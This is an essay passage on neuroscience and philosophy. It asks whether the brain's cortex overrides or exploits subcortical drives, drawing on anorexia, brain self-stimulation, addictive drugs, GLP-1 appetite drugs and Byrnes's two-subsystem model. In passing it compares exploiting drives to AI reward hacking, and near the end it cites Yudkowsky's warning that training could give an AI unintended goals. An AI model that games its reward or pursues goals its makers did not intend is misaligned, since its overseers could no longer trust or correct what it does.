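Anorexia nervosa looks like the most extreme case of the cortex overriding a drive. People with the disorder restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, and some die. They tend to have high levels of ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, so their bodies do seem to be signalling a need for food.

Karin Foerde and her colleagues questioned this view of anorexia in a 2015 study. In a passage quoted by Healio's *Study shows differing neural mechanisms between individuals with, without anorexia* (2015), they note that clinicians have often seen the illness as a misguided ability to "override primary drives". But patients who enter hospital wanting to gain weight still choose low-fat, low-calorie food. If the cortex were simply overriding hunger, a change of goal should change what the patient eats.

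Foerde's group gave a version of the dieters' task to 21 women recently admitted to hospital with anorexia and 21 healthy women. The patients chose high-fat foods less often than the healthy women but low-fat foods about equally often. The patients who chose the fewest high-fat foods also ate the fewest calories at a buffet lunch the next day. The patients' choices were more closely linked than the healthy women's to activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum, which is important for habits. The ventral striatum showed no difference between the groups.

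The researchers suggested that the restriction had become a habit. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa*, a review, describes the same progression, in which a person first restricts food to achieve something and, after enough repetition, does so automatically at the sight of food. Daphna Shohamy, one of Foerde's co-authors, was more cautious about the brain data. She told Columbia News (*Eating Disorder Study Shows How the Brain Dictates Food Choices*) that the patients with the biggest differences in brain activity ate the least, but that this was a correlation and "we don't know what's driving it".

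A follow-up study, *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making following treatment of anorexia* (Foerde, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), tested 24 patients on admission and again once they had reached a normal weight. By then they were no longer starving and were less anxious and depressed, but they chose high-fat foods no more often than before. Before treatment, activity in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, was more closely tied to food choice in the patients than in 29 healthy women. After treatment, that difference was no longer significant. The patients whose caudate activity fell most tended to increase their high-fat choices, as the habit theory predicts, but the correlation was moderate.

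More recent work makes a veto look less likely. In *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026) had patients and healthy women rate foods and then choose quickly between pairs of them. Both groups' choices and reaction times fit the same kind of model, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold. But the evidence seemed to come from different sources in the two groups. Deliberating about food engaged the hippocampus, which is important for memory, in both groups, and also engaged the striatum in the patients.

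So the patients may not be resisting a desire for the cake. But Muratore and colleagues asked them which foods they would prefer to eat, and a patient who has refused cake for ten years may rate it low because she has already ruled it out. The study also tested 31 people per group instead of the planned 45. According to *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa*, a systematic review, most food-choice studies of acutely ill patients come from a single research group, so independent replications would be valuable.

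If the habit theory is right, habit overrides both hunger and the patient's own plans in anorexia. The dorsal striatum belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, so one could still say that this subsystem has overridden a drive. But it has done so through a habit that it learned earlier and can't easily unlearn, whereas Stanovich describes a person freeing herself by reflection.

### Hume's reply

*From Desire to Dread* attributes much of the patients' food choice to fear of gaining weight. This suggests a simpler explanation for many apparent overrides, which is that one drive was stronger than another.

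In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that only a desire can oppose another desire. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", because a belief alone moves nobody. A woman may work out that the mushrooms in her basket are poisonous, but she won't put them down unless she also wants to live. Hume thought people mistake some desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, for reason because these desires are calm and produce little feeling. So when a calm desire overcomes a violent one, people think reason has overcome passion.

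Byrnes's more recent model is similar to this view. In it, a person keeps to a plan only if the thought of it is rewarding overall, and rewards ultimately come from the steering subsystem. The hunger striker would keep to his plan because he expects his comrades' admiration or can vividly imagine it. A nun may be rewarded by the thought of approval from her order and from God. Even if the striker expects to be admired only after his death, the thought of it can reward him while he is alive.

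People don't override their drives for just any goal, which is some evidence for this reply. They starve or stay celibate for their faith, their country or their looks, all of which affect what others think of them. Hardly anyone starves for an arbitrary goal that others don't care about, though a reflective mind free to set its own goals could choose one.

But this reply is too easy to apply, because almost any human project pleases somebody. A defender can always find some approval to credit, just as Musk could always find a limbic motive. The reply also leaves out the cortex's role in creating the conflict. In Hsueh and colleagues' experiment, mice had to risk a shock to get water, and the two needs conflicted because of how the experimenters had wired a lever. In the Maze prison, starving won approval because of ideas about nations and prison uniforms, which no hypothalamus can represent.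 The prisoners' cortex may have been serving the drive for approval, but it also turned that drive against hunger.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The single value signal that Hare and colleagues found fits Hume's view that reason serves the passions slightly better than the view that a separate reasoning faculty rules them, because the signal combines health and taste. The finding doesn't explain why the dieters cared about health. The single-signal account may also be too simple, because *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* suggests that the dorsolateral area may take over representing a food's value when the ventromedial area keeps responding to taste despite the person's goals.

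In the rat experiment, Ferenczi and colleagues gave the animals no competing reward or threat, yet reward seeking fell when they made the prefrontal cortex more excitable. The cortex therefore has connections that can weaken a reward's effect without a competing drive. Nobody knows whether anything other than a drive ever activates those connections in ordinary life.

No study described here comes close to a proper test, which would hold a person's hunger and beliefs constant, weaken the drive that supposedly opposes the hunger, and see whether the restraint collapses. Researchers would have to list the possible drives beforehand, so that nobody could add another after the first ones failed. They might compare people who care unusually little about approval with everyone else, while both groups fasted for a reason that no one else would ever learn. If restraint weakened along with the desire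 for approval, that would support Hume's view. If restraint persisted after the researchers had weakened every drive on the list, override would become the better explanation.

Until one does, it is more reasonable to assume that hunger strikes and celibacy involve one drive competing with another, because this explanation relies on motives that people are already known to have. It fits anorexia less well, since some patients keep restricting food after they sincerely want to stop.

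### How the subcortex pushes back

A person can refuse food for weeks but can rarely stop breathing for more than a couple of minutes. As carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, sensors in and near the brainstem detect it. The urge to breathe grows, and the diaphragm begins to contract against the person's will. Someone who holds his breath until he faints normally starts breathing again while unconscious. The brainstem can operate the breathing muscles without the cortex, so the cortex can only delay breathing.

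Even this defence depends on what the brainstem measures, which is mainly carbon dioxide. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive lower their carbon dioxide without storing much extra oxygen. The urge to breathe then comes late, and some of them pass out under water.

A person can decline to make the movements that eating requires, so the body resists dieting through persistent pressure to eat. A dieter who meets ten temptations a day and resists 95% of them still gives in about 180 times a year. When someone loses weight, their fat tissue releases less of the hormone leptin, their hunger increases and their body uses less energy. These changes can outlast the diet by a year or more, and most people who lose a lot of weight by dieting regain much of it within a few years. Appetite-suppressing drugs help by changing the signals themselves. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation*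 suggests a weakness in cortical control, since the effects of regulating food choices faded once people stopped concentrating on it.

Patients hospitalized for anorexia manage to eat around 4,000 calories a day with supervision and incentives. Foerde and colleagues report that after going home, many struggle to eat enough and lose the weight they gained, although hunger ought to help them keep it.

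## Evidence that the cortex exploits reward signals

Someone who overrides hunger has to keep resisting it, because the hunger continues. Exploiting a drive takes less effort. The woman with the diet cola gets sweetness without energy and doesn't have to resist anything. AI researchers call similar behaviour in their systems reward hacking. In brains, the most extreme examples bypass the senses and act directly on the tissue that produces reward.

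### Electrodes

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the most direct method by accident in the 1950s. Olds was a psychologist with almost no experience of brain surgery. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), he aimed his first electrode at a rat's midbrain and hit the forebrain instead. He let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current whenever it visited a particular corner. The rat kept going back, and when Olds chose a different spot, it came to prefer that one. The laboratory had no lever box to measure this properly, so Milner built one.

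Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, let rats press a lever to deliver electric current to their own brains. There were fifteen rats, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Four of them had electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain. These four spent 75–92% of the time responding when the lever worked and 6–21% when the researchers had disconnected it. Electrodes in several other places had little effect.

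Stimulating the hypothalamus had an even stronger effect. Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that rats with electrodes there pressed a lever about 5,000 times an hour, at the same rate every day for months. When he left the equipment on for two days, one rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they tolerated far stronger shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for either food or stimulation. Some of the rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed for stimulation until they starved.

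These rats obtained the reward signal without its usual benefit, but they are poor evidence that the cortex found the shortcut. An experimenter installed the electrode, and most rats took only a minute or two to discover what the lever did. In the 1970s, Huston and Borbély found that rats could still learn simple movements to obtain hypothalamic stimulation after losing nearly all of the brain above the thalamus. Olds noticed that rats pressed the lever less often the closer the electrode was to the cortex.

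The rats' bodily state still had some effect on their pressing. At some electrode sites, they pressed faster when hungry. One castrated male ignored even the strongest current when his testosterone was low and pressed again after an injection of the hormone. Rats also didn't always seek as much current as they could get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers, one that raised the current slightly with each press and one that lowered it. The rats switched between them and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours.

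The best-known human case involves much more planning. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. According to the extracts in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She continued even though it sometimes disturbed her heartbeat. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, which no rat did. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

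This is a very clear example of exploitation, since she used her intelligence to increase a sensation while her health and family life deteriorated. But it is a single case, and the thalamus is not part of the hypothalamus or brainstem. Frequent pressing also doesn't necessarily indicate pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two earlier patients, concluded that people will repeatedly stimulate some regions for other reasons.

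### Raising dopamine activity by thought

People wouldn't need surgery if they could produce the same effect by thinking. In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) asked people in a brain scanner to make themselves feel motivated, and measured activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small part of the midbrain that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. At first, nobody's methods raised VTA activity consistently. The researchers then showed people an on-screen thermometer that rose and fell with their own VTA activity.

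*Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018) reports that nineteen people received this feedback. Each made fifteen attempts of twenty seconds, or five minutes in total. They then made five more attempts without the thermometer and, on average, still raised their VTA activity above its earlier level. Three comparison groups, which received no feedback, false feedback or feedback from the nucleus accumbens, did not. The test came at the end of the same session, so the skill lasted for minutes without the thermometer, but we can't tell from this test whether it would have lasted until the next day.

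In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, a colleague of the researchers describes taking part. Imagining winning a million dollars barely moved the bar, but imagining a sprint to the finish in front of a cheering crowd raised it sharply. She adds that some people in the comparison groups also managed to activate the region. In Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016), the researchers say they had not tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

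Later studies have been less encouraging. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) combined two experiments with 59 people in total. On average, training barely changed people's ability to raise midbrain activity without feedback, and it made no significant difference whether the feedback had been accurate or inverted. But individuals varied a lot, and those who improved most after accurate feedback also showed larger increases in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and other control regions, which is at least consistent with the cortex controlling midbrain activity. *Co-Boost*, a plan for a trial in cocaine addiction, reports that regular cocaine users could raise VTA activity with feedback but not afterwards, and that the heaviest users were worst at it.

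The largest test is a preregistered trial with 85 people, first described in a 2024 preprint by Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans*. Thirty-four people trained with feedback from reward regions over several sessions, another 34 trained with feedback from unrelated brain networks, and the rest had no training. VTA activity rose over the sessions in both trained groups, but not significantly more in the reward-region group. Lubianiker and colleagues point out that this kind of training is itself a form of reward learning, which could explain why VTA activity also rose in the group trained on unrelated networks.

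Everyone in the trial received a hepatitis B vaccine at the end. People whose VTA activity had risen more tended to produce more antibodies, with a correlation of 0.31. But Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026), a press release on the published version, confirms that antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups. People with high VTA activity had more often been thinking about something they looked forward to.

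So people can probably raise activity in a dopamine region by thinking, but only somewhat, and less selectively than the original study suggested. It is also doubtful that this counts as exploitation, because a scanner measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine, and the midbrain may respond to imagining a race win just as it normally responds when a person looks forward to something. None of these studies reports anyone neglecting the rest of their life to keep imagining rewarding events. Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, in which continuing to daydream brings no further reward, would help explain why.

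### Drugs, contraception and appetite

Addictive drugs do chemically what Olds did with a wire. Cocaine, for example, stops neurons from reabsorbing dopamine, so its level rises whether or not anything good has happened. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish used the learning rule for reward prediction errors to show why this might be so hard to unlearn. He added a term D for the dopamine that the drug itself produces:

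δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error shrinks as the monkey learns to expect juice, but with the drug it never falls below D, however well the user predicts the dose. If D is 1, the learner corrects half of each error, and the drug has no other reward, then the value of taking the drug rises by 0.5 with every dose, reaching 5 after ten doses and 50 after a hundred. The learned value of juice worth 1 never rises above 1.

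Redish's model predicts that if a rat already expects cocaine after one cue and a second cue is added, the rat should learn to value the second cue too, because the prediction error never disappears. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found instead that the first cue largely blocked learning about the second, as it does with food. The brain evidently can learn to expect at least part of a drug's effect. The equation still describes a real danger, since a substance that acts on the error signal itself bypasses the learning that normally keeps values in line with rewards.

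Contraception satisfies the desire for sex, so it counts as exploitation only if the standard is reproduction. By that standard, exploitation is very common. The contraceptive pill goes further than a condom because its hormones act on the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland. They imitate signals that the ovaries normally send, and the brain stops triggering ovulation. A woman who takes the pill is using a false signal to control part of her own subcortex, usually for reasons her hypothalamus can't represent, such as finishing a degree.

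The newest example is a group of drugs that reduce appetite instead of satisfying it. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1. *Recent developments in GPCR signalling in appetite regulation* reports that some brainstem neurons also make GLP-1 and that its receptors in the brain help control appetite. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1 but lasts much longer. Tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. In a 72-week trial cited by *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, people on tirzepatide lost up to 20.9% of their weight, compared with 3.1% on a placebo.

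A barrier keeps large molecules out of most of the brain, but a few places near its surface and fluid-filled spaces lack this barrier. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists at the Crossroads of Circadian Biology* describes the drugs acting in two parts of the brainstem, the area postrema and the nucleus of the solitary tract. When experimenters reduced the number of GLP-1 receptors in the nucleus of the solitary tract, an older drug called liraglutide had less effect on eating and weight. Specialised cells also carry liraglutide into the hypothalamus, and blocking this transport abolished the drug's effects on food intake. In the hypothalamus, liraglutide excites neurons that reduce appetite and suppresses the AgRP neurons, which promote hunger.

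The drugs seem to affect reward as well as hunger. *Neurobiological Mechanisms and Therapeutic Potential of Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists* reports that GLP-1 inhibits dopamine neurons in the VTA and makes food less rewarding. *Revisiting food addiction in the era of GLP-1–based obesity pharmacotherapy* reports that the circuits involved overlap substantially with those for compulsive drug use. *Metabolic inflammation at the adipose-brain axis* describes a six-week trial in people in which tirzepatide markedly reduced appetite and food intake and changed the brain's response to food cues. However, much of the detailed evidence about particular cells comes from animals, and it is still unclear how much each site contributes to weight loss in people.

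Semaglutide reduces hunger by mimicking a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Whether this is exploitation depends on who takes it, because hunger evolved to secure enough energy to live on. Someone with obesity already has enough, so the drug corrects a signal that no longer matches her needs. A thin person who takes it to get thinner is exploiting the signal, because she suppresses hunger that still reflects a need for energy.

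### How the gut detects a false sugar

The body can detect some of these tricks, and researchers have studied this most closely with sugar. The tongue's sweetness sensor responds to both sugar and sweetener, so the body can only distinguish them later.

In 2008, Ivan de Araujo's group looked for that check in mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked a protein that taste cells need to detect it. The review *Dietary sugars* reports that the mice still learned to prefer sucrose because of its calories, and that drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum. Sugar can therefore be rewarding even to an animal that cannot taste its sweetness.

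The hypothalamus seems to be part of this second check. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an experiment on mice that also could not taste sweetness. The mice received sucrose on one side of a box and, on alternate days, the sweetener sucralose on the other. Two groups came to prefer the sucrose side, with average preferences of 70% and 79%. Mice that also lacked one type of hypothalamic neuron showed no preference (50%).

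In 2020 Tan and colleagues traced a route from the gut to the brainstem in mice that could taste normally. They offered the mice solutions of glucose and of the sweetener acesulfame K. *Learning of food preferences* reports that the mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end of 48 hours. Glucose put directly into the intestine activated neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract, the same part of the brainstem where GLP-1 drugs act, but the sweetener didn't. Cutting the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut and other organs to the brainstem, abolished the response to glucose.

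Tan and colleagues also silenced this pathway. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that the mice then never developed a preference for sugar but were still attracted to sweetness. The defence therefore adds a reward for sugar without removing the sweetener's own reward. A mouse with both bottles learns which one contains sugar, but a mouse with only the sweetener has no reason to stop drinking it. The same is true of a person who has only diet cola at home.

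The second check is also fallible. The mice learned to prefer a modified form of glucose over the sweetener, much as they preferred glucose itself, although the body can't burn the modified form for energy. Fructose supplies energy but doesn't activate the pathway, and in a separate experiment, mice unable to taste sweetness learned to prefer glucose but not fructose. The gut therefore detects whether a molecule fits a protein that transports glucose. This is a much better guide to energy than sweetness is, but a chemist who knew about it could fool it too.

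Researchers still disagree about how sugar signals travel from the gut to the brain. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which animals still learned to like flavours paired with glucose after their vagus nerve had been cut below the diaphragm, so there is probably more than one route. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* found that the nerve responds to both sugars and sweeteners, so the brain needs more than nerve activity alone to tell them apart. Blocking the chemical glutamate where gut sensor cells meet the nerve stopped mice from showing their learned preference for sucrose over sucralose, so the brain may distinguish the two by which chemical the cells release. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that none of this establishes how children choose food.

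### Satiety, habituation and tolerance

A reward that stops being rewarding limits the damage an exploit can do. Olds saw this with electrodes in the forebrain. A rat that pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day also pressed about 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. He saw no such limit with electrodes in the hypothalamus. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from the University of Michigan, where Olds worked, describes the same contrast and reports rates of up to 10,000 presses an hour.

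This suggests a rough pattern in which exploits that act later in the reward system face fewer corrections, although nobody has tested it as a general rule. A false taste is still subject to checks in the gut, and false drinking stops relieving a mouse's thirst after enough repetitions. An electrical current in the hypothalamus, or a drug that raises dopamine directly, acts after most of those checks.

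Tolerance is the main correction left for drugs. With repeated use, the brain's opioid receptors respond less, so the same dose gives less pleasure. This protects people only if they then lose interest, and many take more instead. The higher dose can be fatal, because tolerance to the pleasure tends to build up faster than tolerance to an opioid's effect on the brainstem circuits that control breathing.

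### Refusing a reward in advance

Most people who believe that heroin feels wonderful have never tried it and don't intend to. The learning rule explains this, though it would be strange if the cortex simply pursued the largest reward it could find. A person chooses by the value V she has already learned, not by the reward r that an untried drug would deliver. When she imagines taking heroin, she pictures an addict who has stolen from his sister, and that picture is unpleasant by her present values. She could learn to value heroin differently only by taking it.

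She refuses heroin to protect her health, but also because she cares about her children and expects that the drug would make her care less about them and more about heroin. The woman with the thalamic electrode seems to have reasoned the same way when she asked someone to limit her access to the stimulation. By then it had changed what she wanted, so her resolve never lasted.

Experience in Vietnam suggests that whether people refuse a drug depends heavily on their circumstances. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed US soldiers who had come home in 1971. Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and pure, and about a fifth had been addicted. Few would have expected this of themselves before the war. But only about one in twenty of the addicted men became addicted again within a year of returning. Availability had weakened the soldiers' refusal,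 and going home largely restored it, even in men who had felt the drug's reward.

People accept a change in what they want when their other goals favour it. Millions take semaglutide because they would like to want less food, and some people with opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's pleasure. Resistance to such changes therefore doesn't reliably protect the hypothalamus's drives, since someone who refuses heroin for their children's sake may still take a drug that suppresses hunger.

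### What one brain can do alone

Nearly all of these exploits need tools that no single person could have made. A lone forager could chew coca leaves, but the drug would enter the blood slowly and have a mild effect. Chemists isolated pure cocaine only around 1860, about when doctors began using hypodermic syringes. Semaglutide required a pharmaceutical industry and decades of hormone research. These cases may therefore be better evidence of what a civilisation can do to a drive than of what one cortex does to its subcortex.

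Several exploits don't seem to come from a brain trying to satisfy its own drives. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin's sweetness in 1879 when he noticed the taste on his hands after a day in the laboratory, and Olds found his effect because of a misplaced wire. The people who run a cigarette company want money and their colleagues' respect, so their brains may be serving their own drives well while exploiting their customers' drives.

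Some exploits need no technology. Masturbation brings sexual pleasure without any chance of conception, and many other primates do it too. Biologists disagree about whether it is a harmless by-product of the sex drive or has benefits such as reducing infection. Either way, it does little harm to reproduction, so there has been little selection against it. People can also chew food and spit it out. Most exploits of this kind are weak, partly because the senses and the gut have evolved over millions of years to deal with what an animal can do by itself. Purified cocaine has existed for only about six human generations, which leaves little time for similar defences to evolve.

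The argument from tools has a weakness, because it explains only who can invent an exploit, and using one takes very little ability. Olds's rats learned to use the lever within a minute or two, and people can buy sweeteners and cigarettes in a shop. If individual brains were strongly disposed to secure the benefit behind each signal, few people would have used these products, but billions have. This suggests that a lack of means was the main thing that kept earlier brains from exploiting their own drives, and that refusal was a secondary barrier, which is strong for some rewards and almost absent for others.

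## Whether the subcortex has goals that can be betrayed

Saying that the cortex serves or exploits the subcortex suggests that they are two parties and that one can betray the other. A woman who takes semaglutide suppresses her hunger, but it would be odd to say that she has wronged her hypothalamus. Some researchers think the comparison fails here, arguing either that the brain doesn't divide into a master and a servant or that neither part has goals to betray.

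### The triune brain

The best-known account of the brain as several agents is the triune brain theory of Paul MacLean, who also coined the term "limbic system". The theory holds that the human brain evolved in three stages. Reptiles had the basal ganglia and brainstem, early mammals added a limbic system for emotion, and later mammals added a neocortex for thought. In a passage reproduced in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, MacLean compared the three to connected "biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and subjectivity. The theory became popular with the public after Carl Sagan wrote about it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Gene Expression in Neurons Solves a Brain Evolution Puzzle* (2023). Musk similarly describes AI as a third layer on top of the limbic system and the cortex.

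*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains that neurobiologists rejected MacLean's theory long ago, although many introductory psychology textbooks still teach it. Evolution did not lay new structures over old ones, and flexible behaviour did not arrive with a new top layer. If the theory were right, the subcortex could have goals, because it would have something like a mind of its own.

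The supposedly reptilian parts are much older than reptiles. The earliest jawed fish had basal ganglia (*Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, Scientific American). Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, have them too. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) reports that lampreys also have a forerunner of the cortex, the pallium, which contains a map of the visual field, maps of the body and a motor area where electrical stimulation produces a wide range of movements. Lampreys and mammals may have evolved these areas separately, but Cisek thinks the similarities in their wiring and chemistry point to a common ancestor. In his account, the early vertebrate brain already had almost all the basic parts of a mammal's brain.

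The older parts have also kept changing. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* (2023) describes clusters of cells in the human brainstem that researchers have not seen in other species.

In Cisek's reconstruction, the distant ancestors of vertebrates had a region at the front of the nervous system that controlled the general state of the body by releasing hormones. Most of this region became the hypothalamus. One part dealt with smell, which let an animal judge food before swallowing it. That part grew into the forebrain, and a patch of the forebrain later became the cortex. Cisek therefore treats the cortex as a subregion of part of the hypothalamus, enlarged to handle the many ways of finding food on land.

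This history gives some support to the view that the cortex serves the drives, since the cortex seems to have begun as equipment for satisfying them. But it is weak evidence about what the cortex does now, because body parts can change function as they evolve. Two of the tiny bones in the human ear, for example, were part of the jaw in our distant ancestors and now carry sound.

### Loops, and what survives of the two subsystems

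The parts of the brain also depend on one another from moment to moment. Each area of the cortex sends signals to a matching area of the striatum, and these return through the rest of the basal ganglia and the thalamus to roughly where they started. The basal ganglia also influence the brainstem directly. Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's description of such loops in lampreys, with separate loops for tracking prey, fleeing and clinging to a rock. The striatum blocks all these actions by default and releases one when activity in the matching part of the pallium becomes strong enough.

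Cisek concludes that the brain has no single system for making decisions. Circuits in the hypothalamus determine whether an animal feeds or rests, and circuits in the midbrain determine whether it approaches or flees. The basal ganglia may select between walking and reaching, while the cortex seems to select which of two fruits to grasp. So when a hungry woman reaches for a loaf, her cortex isn't carrying out an order from her hypothalamus. In *Brain changes with evolution*, part of the notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett likewise finds no anatomical justification for the idea that a thinking cortex regulates an emotional limbic system.

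But loops don't rule out a division of labour. A thermostat and a boiler form a loop, and an engineer can still say which one measures the temperature. Byrnes calls the triune theory rubbish, while admitting that his own model looks a bit like it. He divides the brain by how its wiring arises, whereas MacLean divided it by evolutionary age. In Byrnes's model, the earliest vertebrates already had a simple learner and a simple steering subsystem, and both have grown since. The lamprey's pallium is consistent with this, and so are the cell counts showing that the genome specifies the hypothalamus and brainstem in much more detail than the cortex.

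So the distinction between learned and innate circuits still stands, as does the proposal that the innate circuits train the learned ones. But the cortex and the hypothalamus have had half a billion years to adapt to each other, so anyone who uses the model has to drop the idea that a more capable cortex arrived late and took over an animal that was already complete. That idea made the brain look especially relevant to AI, because people are now adding a capable system to a world that worked without it.

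### Two gears in one machine

Byrnes also denies that either subsystem is an agent. In *Big picture of motivation*, last revised in June 2026, he writes that the learning subsystem can't think a thought unless the steering subsystem has endorsed it, and that the steering subsystem doesn't understand the world and has no explicit goals for the future.

Byrnes gives the example of a person considering brain surgery to change their own steering subsystem. The assessors reduce this idea to a list of predicted reactions, the steering subsystem applies its fixed rules to the list, and the result may well be favourable. Byrnes says that readers who think the learner has outwitted the steering subsystem are "still not getting it", and he suggests imagining two connected gears in a single machine.

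In Byrnes's model, an assessor predicts how good a thought is, and the steering subsystem often returns that prediction unchanged. It can replace the prediction if other information contradicts it, which Byrnes thinks happens when a salt-starved rat sees the lever that used to bring disgusting brine. Thoughts about medicine or politics presumably get little correction, so the hypothalamus's apparent approval of a plan may mostly be the learner's own prediction returning to it.

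Others who divide the brain in a similar way describe it differently. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the steering subsystem "sets the goals". In *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex in order to build AI, describes people as intelligent models living in the neocortex, trapped in a body that an "ignorant brute, the old brain" largely controls. Byrnes answers in *Two subsystems* that Hawkins contradicts himself, since the same book says the neocortex's model has no goals or values of its own. A model without goals couldn't hope for a better future or resent the old brain for spoiling it.

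Byrnes makes a similar point with MuZero, the game-playing program. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and would not develop a goal such as justice. This is a good argument against the idea that the cortex starts out with goals of its own, but a weaker one against the idea that it acquires goals through reward and keeps them after the reward stops, as the man who keeps a promise to his dead mother may have done.

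When a reader asked how a brainstem could supervise something so much smarter than itself, Byrnes asked what failure would look like. He then conceded that people who insist on treating the steering subsystem as an agent would presumably say it "wants" a person to eat more under certain conditions, and that Ozempic subverts this desire. He would say the same of caffeine and melatonin. The reader agreed that the subsystems aren't agents, but still thought a learner could find and exploit the steering subsystem's mistakes.

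Byrnes's argument rules out a conflict between two agents, but the reader seems right that exploitation doesn't require one. A tenant who tapes over a smoke alarm defeats it and makes the house less safe, even though the alarm has no desires. Similarly, researchers don't need to decide whether the hypothalamus has desires to measure whether a brain has obtained a signal without the usual benefit.

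### A thermostat, a hypothalamus and a person

There is still a respectable case for talking about goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever this predicts its behaviour well, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to ascribe goals to whole groups. The paper notes that nobody set the field of mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but anyone watching the field could infer that goal.

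A thermostat turns on the heating when its sensor is cold. Saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C is less accurate and adds nothing to that description. Someone who assumes it wants this can correctly predict that the heating will come on when a window opens, but will be wrong if somebody holds a candle under the sensor, because the heating then stays off in a freezing room. Chin and colleagues deny that a thermostat sets and achieves goals of its own, since a person outside it chose the temperature. Any goal the candle defeats belongs to the person in the cold room.

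The hypothalamus is a better candidate for having goals. If we assume it wants the body to have enough energy, we can predict that hunger will return after a diet cola, that it will grow as a dieter loses fat, and that a mouse will work for food when its AgRP neurons are active. But finding the food depends largely on the rest of the brain. And the predictions fail when the signals are false, as they do with the candle. An agent that wanted energy would try to avoid a weekly injection that destroyed its appetite, but the hypothalamus has no way of detecting the syringe.

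Cisek describes hunger more modestly, as a condition that motivates actions that tend to remove it. He adds that this doesn't require the brain to represent the condition or compare it with a target. On this description, the body can regulate its energy without any part of it wanting energy.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends a stricter test for AI systems. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because their learning depends on what their outputs achieve, and that systems trained only on correct answers are not. If the same test applies to brains, the innate circuits of the hypothalamus fail it, since rewards don't train them. The cortex and basal ganglia might pass, but only while reward signals reach them. The agent would then be the cortex and subcortex together, which is also Byrnes's view.

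A person passes every one of these tests. She can adopt a goal, drop it, and find another way when someone blocks the first. She can also discover that somebody has deceived her and act on it, as an employer does when he sacks an accountant for falsifying the books. The hypothalamus never discovers that a drug has fooled it. It therefore seems to have goals only in a thin sense, which is enough for a drug to fool it but not for anyone to betray it. If people use hunger drugs or heroin in ways they come to regret, they are the injured party.

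### Ice cream

Even in the thin sense, we still have to specify which goal we mean. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem on the Bankless podcast. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual passes on its genes through its own offspring and by helping its relatives. Yet people don't try to maximise this. They want sex and sweet, fatty food, which used to lead to descendants, but now they use contraception and eat ice cream. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training could give an AI goals its makers didn't intend.

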